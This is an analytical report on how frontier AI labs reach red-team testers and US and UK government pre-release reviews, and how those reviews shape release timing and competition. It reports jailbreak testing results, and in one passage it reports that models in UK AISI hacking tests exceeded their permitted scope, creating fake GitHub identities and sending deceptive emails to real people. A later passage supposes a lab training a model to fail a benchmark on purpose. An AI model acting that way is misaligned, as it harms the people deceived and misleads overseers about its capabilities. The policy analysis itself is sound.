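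Sharing among Forum members may also have become more closely tied to their commercial interests. *Frontier Model Forum*, a commentary on geopolitical risk, cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to exchange ways of detecting Chinese companies that train on their models' outputs. Such training can spread dangerous capabilities without the original safeguards, and it also helps competitors catch up, so the members have both safety and commercial reasons to stop it.

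The Frontier Model Forum has made some of its work public, including a system for rating hacking-related jailbreaks that it released in November 2026. The system rates how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many kinds of task it works on, and how easy it is to use and to discover. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to CVSS, a standard severity scale for software flaws. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* invites public comments until 21 December.

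These criteria closely match a draft that Anthropic published in July after working with industry partners. Members therefore strongly influenced the rating system before outsiders could comment. In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for ease of discovery. This makes sense because fewer attackers can use a secret method, but it also means an NDA can make a weakness look less serious.

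Developers outside the Forum can join other groups. The Open Secure AI Alliance had more than 120 members by August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). But companies may be less willing to share a working jailbreak with such a large group.

### Who gets the testers' time

Good testers are scarce, and labs cannot always get their help by paying more. METR, an independent evaluator, has not accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses significant free access to models. It therefore chooses its projects without regard to what labs would pay, but still depends on their cooperation. IAPS reports that METR, Apollo Research and CAISI are all short of time and access.

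METR's published work is mostly with the largest developers. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release in June 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside AI companies, which METR describes in *Why donate?*. Companies also report incidents to METR privately, according to its *June 2026 progress report*. Repeated work with a lab can reinforce that lab's advantage, because testers who already know its systems can look for more complex weaknesses. Anthropic reported the same benefit from its long collaboration with government testers.

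Private companies and non-profits also test models. The company Gray Swan publishes safety results for new models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The non-profit FAR.AI tests models for several labs before release, and its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four leading models. The available figures measure different things, but they show how much the scale of testing varies.

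| Testing | Published scale |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, 2025 | More than 5,000 hours in three campaigns |
| METR's test of part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, 2026 | One staff member for three weeks |
| FAR.AI's comparison of four models, 2026 | Several hundred thousand prompts |
| Gray Swan's public record, late 2026 | 78 model reports and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations |

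Five thousand hours is about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. At an illustrative rate of $150 an hour, it would cost $750,000. Automated attacks can be much cheaper. FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using its tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak of the strongest models it tested, if one exists. For this kind of test, expert time is probably a tighter limit than computing power. Tests in which agents work for hours need more computing power, and METR relies on free access, which suggests that its bill would otherwise be substantial.

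Labs without access to a tester's private findings can still learn something from public scores. In Gray Swan's tests, a single attack got past the chemical-weapons safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's engineers can see that their model did worse, but Gray Swan keeps its test questions private.

The largest labs may soon gain influence over who can work as an evaluator. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to start a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the body would certify outside auditors. Certification could increase the supply of trusted testers, but strict requirements could also keep new evaluators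 out if customers began to insist on certification.

### When a finding costs more than it brings

A red-team finding can seriously harm a lab if someone else hears about it first. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Amazon engineers reported a weakness in the model's safeguards against hacking to the US Commerce Department. The government imposed export controls the same day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for everyone. The Miami Herald (2026) reports that the shutdown lasted 19 days.

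The two sides gave conflicting accounts of what Anthropic knew. *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports Sacks's claim that the company had a chance to act. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and provided no details of the threat. Amazon develops competing models but has also invested billions in Anthropic, so it is far from clear that Amazon wanted to hurt a competitor.

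OpenAI had a much easier time with the flaws in ChatGPT Agent because CAISI reported them directly, so OpenAI could fix them before the public heard about them. The comparison is imperfect because the weaknesses were different and the government had become more worried about AI hacking by 2026. Still, a finding is much more useful to a lab that has time to respond. Amazon and Anthropic had both signed the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, which covers jailbreaks, but that did not prevent the shutdown.

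A lab may not want even a private report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that written evidence of a risk could later help someone sue the lab for negligence. The tests can also go wrong. In August 2026, UK AISI told OpenAI about 19 events in which models had gone beyond the permitted scope of a hacking test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another lab's models.

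FAR.AI's comparison gives a rough sense of how much access to red-team findings matters. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four models and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a category. It found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It spent less than $300 finding one for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and $58 developing an attack on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every category.

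The two strongest models came from the labs with the best-documented record of government red-teaming, which is consistent with access giving them an advantage. But Google also belongs to the Forum, and its model did badly. FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found belonged to a known class with existing defences, and that some of the attacks used material from public forums. Four models are too few to separate the effect of access from that of money and effort, but the weaker labs could have fixed many of these problems without secret findings.

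Private findings probably matter most to labs that have already dealt with the publicly known attacks. A lab also has to act on the findings to benefit from them. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, with evidence that the model had given guidance on making a chemical weapon, and received only an automated email in response.

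## Entry to government testing programmes

A lab can enter a government testing programme only by agreement with a government body, which decides whose models to examine and how much to tell each developer. The lab cannot buy a government test, although it can buy votes on Arena or an outside red-team. The most important testing programme in the United States now follows rules that the public and many AI companies have never seen.

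### CAISI's agreements with US labs

CAISI, the US government's AI testing unit, works under voluntary agreements with individual companies. It signed the first two with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that these agreements gave the government access to each company's major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests or include other leading developers.

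Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson as saying that both partnerships were continuing on updated terms.

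According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do, including things they would normally refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI's agreements with developers also allow testing in classified environments, which a lab would find very hard to reproduce on its own.

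NIST does not say how many of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations involved each company. OpenAI and Anthropic probably account for much of the testing before release, since CAISI announced the other three agreements on the same day as the total.

The programme has also been politically unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. In May, without explanation, the Commerce Department took down the part of its website describing the three new agreements. Anthropic kept its agreement, so it does not seem to have lost its place in the programme because of the dispute.

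### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, four weeks after the new agreements, the president issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave intelligence and security agencies the leading role in testing the most capable models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans about a month before the order. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* reports that a planned mandatory 90-day review became a voluntary 30-day one. There is no public evidence that the three labs caused this change.

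Section 3 gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers. It put three bodies in charge: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codebreaking; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. NIST has only a consulting role, so a good relationship with CAISI may now help a lab less.

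The process begins with the benchmark, which measures how good models are at hacking. Officials use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives no figure and leaves the decision to the NSA's director, who consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Officials then share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", a phrase that leaves a lot of room for unequal treatment. They could give one lab a detailed account of its model's hacking ability and another lab only a yes or no, and still comply with the order.

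A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property. Under the order, this period comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", although many news reports describe it as the 30 days before public release. The order does not specify how long the partners have the model before the public does.

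The developer and the government choose these trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, and elsewhere the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of operators that need help. Early partners can also be paying customers, so choosing them has commercial value for the developer.

The last clause of section 3 bars using the section to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models, so a lab may skip the review. But the order's general provisions state that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government. A lab that wants a review therefore cannot use the order to demand one.

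The Congressional Research Service expects labs that take part to work more closely with security agencies but also to face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-team results. Staying out may carry a risk too. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend two models, which gave other labs a reason to cooperate with a voluntary review. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the government had never before used this power to control access to an AI model.

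### A framework for invited companies

The White House finished the framework on time but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had given feedback on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that these three companies and Meta had not seen the details before officials presented the framework on 4 August. Both accounts can be true if the three labs saw a draft but not the final text. Their feedback still gave them a chance to influence the rules before other companies knew what was in them.

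*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" as attendees at the August meeting. Other reports describe a narrower group. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from their conversations. Some small companies therefore took part, but most apparently did not.

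People briefed at the meeting soon described parts of the framework to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that present a "national security risk", but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, the lab must keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Officials from several agencies carry out the review and asked for models as close to release as possible.

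The limit on employees could slow a lab's work. As Nolan points out, it seems to restrict a lab's use of its own model while the government examines it, and labs often use unreleased models internally. A lab that knows about this rule can schedule the review for when its researchers need the model least.

The framework exempts open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported. This could help their developers by sparing them a month of review. But some developers told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and they did not know whether they could submit an open model voluntarily. The exemption may not last, since Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering including open models.

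The government has not published a list of participants. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia.

Some of these companies also signed a separate public pledge in September, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls. The pledge does not disclose the secret framework, and signing it does not prove that a company took part in the reviews.

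The table combines these accounts. A dash means only that they do not name the company.

| Company | CAISI agreement | Commented on the draft framework | Named as attending or taking part in August | Signed the September pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2024, since updated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2024, since updated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | – | Yes | – |
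| xAI | May 2026 | – | – | Yes |
| Meta | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | – | – | Yes | Yes |

Being left out matters little to a company whose models are far below the threshold. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework. The secrecy is a bigger problem for a lab that nobody has briefed and whose next model might cross the threshold. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry concern that such firms will not volunteer for a review they know too little about. The government would then miss some of the models it most wants to review.

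When Axios published *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was also unclear whether any foreign government, including allies, could become a trusted partner.

### The campaign to publish the framework

On 9 September, 28 organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology sent the president a letter asking him to publish the framework. They accept that some parts may need to stay secret but ask for the standards, requirements and procedures. They argue that sharing these only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source labs at a disadvantage and could lead to regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over the rules meant to restrain them. The signatories are mostly advocacy groups and think tanks, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer organisation Public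 Citizen. The letter gives no example of a lab that the secrecy has harmed.

By then the non-profit Protect Democracy had already sued the government for the documents. It had requested them on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to federal records, and filed the suit on 1 September when the agencies did not produce them. In its complaint, Protect Democracy asks for the framework's text, the participants' names, and the criteria for granting or withholding access to models, but not for the classified threshold. It argues that without this information, an excluded company cannot find out why the government excluded it or what it is missing.

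*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), Protect Democracy's own page on the case, adds that the administration has used regulatory power to pit companies against each other and has retaliated against AI companies before. Secret criteria would make such favouritism harder to detect, but Allen offers no evidence that favouritism has affected the reviews.

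Some businesses that use AI models support the suit. Arthur Rothrock says he heads a company that makes AI litigation software (*Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, 2026). Tom Chavez is a partner in a firm that creates and invests in AI start-ups (*Declaration of Tom Chavez in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, 2026). Companies like these could lose business if a competitor becomes a trusted partner and gets a better model first.

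CBS News reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September. On 30 October the government refused to release any of it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's letter and its index of the 30 records, which total 60 pages. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. A May draft of an executive order on AI security, also seven pages, is the document the government identified as the record on its legal authority. The other 28 records are messages to AI labs about trusted partners, totalling 46 pages.

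The refusal came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still unpublished in early November, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons for withholding it.

Those reasons have changed since August, when a White House official told Axios that the administration would not share documents with everyone merely because they were unclassified. The October letter instead argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and relies on a FOIA exemption that applies only to properly classified records. The official's remark, however, had implied that the framework was not classified. The government may have classified it later, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. The letter also cites a 2015 law on sharing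 cybersecurity information, the confidentiality of government deliberations and, for the messages to labs, commercial confidentiality.

The Next Web suggests a better argument, which the administration had not made publicly: a detailed framework would show hostile governments what the reviewers check and what they miss. This is a good reason to protect the tests and the threshold, but a less convincing one for hiding who conducts a review, how long it takes or how a company can apply. Adversaries would learn little from those facts, and officials have already given them to several competing companies.

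### How officials choose trusted partners

According to the index, the 28 messages told AI labs which trusted partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before release. The government says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists that it received for national security purposes. It seems that a lab submits a list of customers and officials decide which of them may use the model.

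The messages were sent between 25 June and 17 September, an average of one every three days. The first went out five weeks before the framework's date, so officials were already approving partners while still writing the rules. Protect Democracy alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its newest models to partners vetted by the government.

A lab inside this process can give chosen customers its best model while others wait, and it learns what kinds of customers the officials accept. An uninvited lab with an equally capable model would have to work this out for itself. The index does not show how many labs received messages, so the messages could all concern two or three companies.

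Companies may also gain from GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House launched in July under another part of the order. AI companies can join voluntarily, but the White House did not name any that had. The government's index lists no record of the terms for companies taking part.

### Preparing for a secret threshold

A lab that knows the threshold can plan a release with more confidence. Suppose a model is covered if it scores 60 or more on a hacking test, and a lab measures its unfinished model at 55 with a standard error of three points. If the measurement error follows a normal distribution,

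chance that the model is covered = 1 − Φ(5 / √(3² + u²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and u is the lab's uncertainty about the threshold, as a standard deviation. For a lab that knows the threshold, u is zero and the chance is about 5%. A lab whose best guess is also 60, but with an uncertainty of 10 points, gets about 32%. The first lab can reasonably announce a launch date, while the second needs to keep a month free or ask the government for a decision.

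The real threshold may combine several measurements, and knowing it would help a lab only if its own test closely matched the classified one. Labs that receive detailed government assessments are best placed to build such a test, because they can compare the official results with their own.

A lab that wants to avoid the review has a reason to score just below the threshold, unlike on a leaderboard, where every lab wants a high score. It could remove material about hacking from the training data, which would make the model less dangerous and so serve the order's purpose. It could also train the model to fail only the kinds of task in the benchmark, leaving it just as dangerous in other ways. A lab that hopes to sell to banks and government agencies might instead want the review, since completing it could reassure those customers.

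A lab can prepare for the framework's other rules without knowing the threshold. It can build secure storage and access logs, compile its customer list and plan other work for its engineers during the review. None of this is very difficult, but a lab that learns of the requirements only when its model is finished may need weeks to meet them.

There is no public evidence that any lab has tuned a model to the threshold or even knows what it is. There is better evidence that the largest labs have had practice with government reviews. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model later that month, as Forlini reports. Semafor expected the framework to resemble these earlier reviews. If it does, the labs that went through them probably learned more about what officials want than they could have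 from a seven-page document.

Labs seem to think advance knowledge is valuable. Axios reported in August that companies wanted to know early whether models in development were likely to fall under the framework. An uninvited lab can in principle ask about its own model, because the order allows any developer to approach the government. But it would not know how officials reach their answer and could not tell from a single decision whether its next model would be covered.

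### Private results for US labs and public reports on Chinese ones

CAISI has treated weaknesses in Chinese models differently from those in American ones. It reported the flaws in ChatGPT Agent to OpenAI privately, but it has published its evaluations of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's. In June 2026 Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials praising CAISI for comparing leading Chinese models with US ones "in a public fashion" and for publishing research on significant security vulnerabilities (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

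CAISI has practical reasons for this difference. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI does not need the company's permission to test them. US labs give CAISI unreleased models, often in versions without safeguards, and would probably stop if it published every weakness it found. Keeping an unfixed flaw secret also protects the lab's users.

The arrangement still gives US labs a commercial advantage over Chinese competitors. A customer can read a US government report on a Chinese model's security flaws but may find no comparable report on an American model. The customer might wrongly conclude that the American model has no serious flaws, when CAISI may have found some and reported them only to the developer. The US lab also gets time to fix its model before customers learn of the flaws. The Chinese developer does benefit from being able to study the published findings without having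 signed an agreement, but all its competitors can study them too.

CAISI may have stopped releasing public reports in June 2026. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported on 9 June that officials had told CAISI to pause them while the government implemented the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Transformer later described the pause as fact. In his letter responding to the news coverage, Senator Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish, arguing that more published research from CAISI "deepens America's AI competitive ecosystem" for developers of models and benchmarks (quoted in Senator Budd's office, 2026). The letter cites the Journal's article, so it does not independently confirm the pause.

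Other public testing continued at NIST, which opened its AI Technology Evaluation to applicants in July. Scale AI published its chemistry benchmark in October through its partnership with CAISI. Neither replaces CAISI's reports on named models. A pause in those reports would end the public criticism of Chinese models, but it would widen the gap between labs with agreements and everyone else, because labs with agreements could still receive their own results.

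### Access in the United Kingdom and the European Union

UK AISI also relies on voluntary cooperation, since no law obliges a lab to give it a model before release. Transformer describes the institute as the British government's main office for overseeing the most advanced AI. A lab therefore has one obvious place to go in Britain, whereas several agencies share the work in the United States.

UK AISI sometimes publishes unflattering results about named US models. Of the 19 unauthorised actions it disclosed in August 2026, Nolan attributes 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5. During the hacking tests, the models targeted real people and organisations, creating fake identities on the code-hosting site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and switched off important safeguards, so ordinary users might not have seen the same behaviour. A lab that cooperates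 with UK AISI gets expert findings but risks bad publicity that competitors can avoid by staying away.

The European Union relies on law instead of invitations. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and reduce serious risks. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The European Commission can also designate models below that level. A small lab can estimate before training whether its next model will cross the threshold. The threshold is a much cruder measure than a hacking test, but every developer has the same information about it.

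The European Commission can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, to check compliance when a developer's documents are insufficient or to investigate a serious risk. It can demand access through an API or to the source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. These evaluations are for enforcing the law, and labs cannot count on them for the regular, detailed feedback that OpenAI and Anthropic have received from British and American testers.

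## Government testing and the timing of model releases

Government testers can help a lab fix its model, but the lab may have to postpone the launch while they work. In the summer of 2026, US officials kept new models by Anthropic and OpenAI off general sale for 19 and 13 days. Such delays matter more to AI labs than they would to drug companies, because a lab may replace its best model within three months.

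### When a review causes a delay

Suppose a lab could launch a model on day L, and officials begin a review on day R that takes d days. If the lab waits for the result,

delay = max(0, R + d − L)

A 30-day review delays a model's release only if it begins less than 30 days before the planned launch, and beginning on the launch date causes the full 30-day delay. Officials have asked for models as close to release as possible, so labs have limited room to start early.

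If officials review two labs' models at the same time for 30 days each, neither lab gains on the other, though both lose ground to developers outside the review. But if officials can review only one model at a time, the second lab waits 60 days, and the first gets a month's head start even if the models are equally good.

### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

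Three days after the release, Amazon's jailbreak report led the Commerce Department to impose the export controls that made Anthropic suspend both models. The order required a licence before any foreign national could access either.

The order had little precedent. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the department relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and the other covers exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote access to software as outside export controls. Labs therefore had little reason to plan for such an order.

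*U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the department feared military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Anthropic says that only the most skilled human experts can match Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting software flaws. InfoQ (2026) reports that Mythos had found 23,019 issues, of which 6,202 were of high or critical severity. If a jailbreak could unlock those abilities in Fable 5, any customer could have used them. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the concern had a factual basis, but they know of no precedent for a licence requirement that covers foreign nationals of every country.

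Anthropic denied that the jailbreak was that powerful. Amazon's method had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models and reported that several less capable ones found the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. It also argued that recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

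David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, took the opposite view. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* quotes him saying that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". But he also said the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release as soon as possible.

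The controls ended in two stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies could then use it. On 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

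By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

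Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It offered dedicated research teams, a significant amount of computing power, and technical staff to work alongside the evaluators. These commitments could make later reviews faster, but a small lab would struggle to match them.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

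OpenAI had more warning. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the model at the White House in early June. Even so, the government's conditions were stricter than the company expected.

The White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the aim was to let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

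On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer. OpenAI said such a process should not "become the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders of computer systems. It agreed to the government's request because it thought this was the surest way to a general release within weeks.

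CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On the night of 7 July, OpenAI announced that the model would launch publicly two days later. Mitchell reported that the administration had given the company a "green light", but a White House official denied this. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) confirms the broad release on 9 July.

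| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the restriction | Licence requirement from the Commerce Department | Request from two White House offices |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who had access meanwhile | No customers | About 20 approved companies at first |
| Time off general sale | 19 days | 13 days |
| What came before general access | A new classifier, CAISI tests and commitments to the government | CAISI tests and meetings with officials |

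The two restrictions partly offset each other in the competition between Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, which would have given Fable 5 17 days on general sale before then. Instead, Fable 5 had 11 days, three in June and eight in July, so Anthropic lost about six days of its lead over OpenAI. Both companies lost more time relative to competitors whose launches the government did not restrict.

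The approved companies also had a 13-day head start over other businesses that wanted to use GPT-5.6. It was also unclear which agency a lab should approach. KEYT, a television station, reported that AI companies were confused, because the White House had made the request to OpenAI and the Commerce Department had issued the order to Anthropic.

### The charge of de facto licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration sets the standards for labs' best models, chooses who gets them early and decides when the public can have them. In its view, these steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone. The think tank doubts that OpenAI agreed to the limited preview voluntarily, because the government had forced a competitor's models off the market only two weeks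 earlier.

It also warns that a president could hold back one company's model while allowing a competitor to launch, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. It gives no example of this happening. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

A White House official denied giving OpenAI a green light, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* suggests that practice differs from this position, citing a CNBC report that labs' lists of early-access partners will need government approval.

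The official was right that the June executive order does not require labs to get a licence. But the Commerce Department had just used a separate power to cut off all users' access to Anthropic's models, so OpenAI had good commercial reasons to treat the request as more than advice. It then accepted conditions that it openly disliked.

The arrangement gives labs less assurance than a licence normally would that they can sell their products. Fable 5 lost its customers three days after launch, despite weeks of government testing. Both Anthropic and the Center for American Progress want Congress to set out how the government may block or restrict a model. Anthropic asks for a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. The think tank also wants mandatory disclosure and court review.

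### US tests before British ones

Politico reported on 24 September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US officials had reviewed them. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September.

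The administration wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. The senior official explained to Politico that the developers are American and that reviewing first has been "our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). If the policy existed in June, it did not keep British testers from testing Fable 5 before its launch.

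Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI. The company said that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the government to add domestic and international partners.

A lab waits longer if the US and British governments test its model in sequence rather than at the same time. If the US tests take 30 days and the British tests take 20, simultaneous testing takes 30 days and sequential testing takes 50. A lab in a hurry could launch after the US review and let UK AISI test the public version, but users would then have the model before the lab could fix any problems UK AISI found.

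The request does not seem to have lasted long. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, so US developers could again give UK AISI early access without going against the administration's wishes. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to the Reuters account in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

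### What a month is worth

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, gives a rough way to express these delays as differences in ability. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate,

index points per delay = days of delay × 14 / 365

The last column of the table compares each delay with the 84 days between the releases of Fable 5 on 9 June and its successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September. The September date comes from Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

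| Period | Days | Equivalent in index points | Share of an 84-day release interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6's limited preview | 13 | 0.5 | 15% |
| Fable 5's suspension | 19 | 0.7 | 23% |
| A full 30-day review | 30 | 1.2 | 36% |
| Time needed to gain five points | 130 | 5.0 | 155% |

A lab with a five-point lead is about four months ahead of the trend, so a 30-day delay would use up a little under a quarter of its lead. A lab that is only one point ahead could lose first place during the same delay.

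The delay looks more important when compared with the interval between releases. Suppose two labs finish equally good models on the same day every 84 days, and only one has to wait 30 days for a review. Its competitor would have the newer model on sale 36% of the time. The lag would stay at 30 days, because the reviewed lab's models would still come out 84 days apart. It could grow if the restrictions on staff use during a review slowed work on the next model.

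OpenAI's recent releases were similarly close together. It announced GPT-6 Astra in September, about eight to twelve weeks after the general release of GPT-5.6. Two intervals are too few to establish a normal pace for autumn 2026, and they cover both small upgrades and larger ones.

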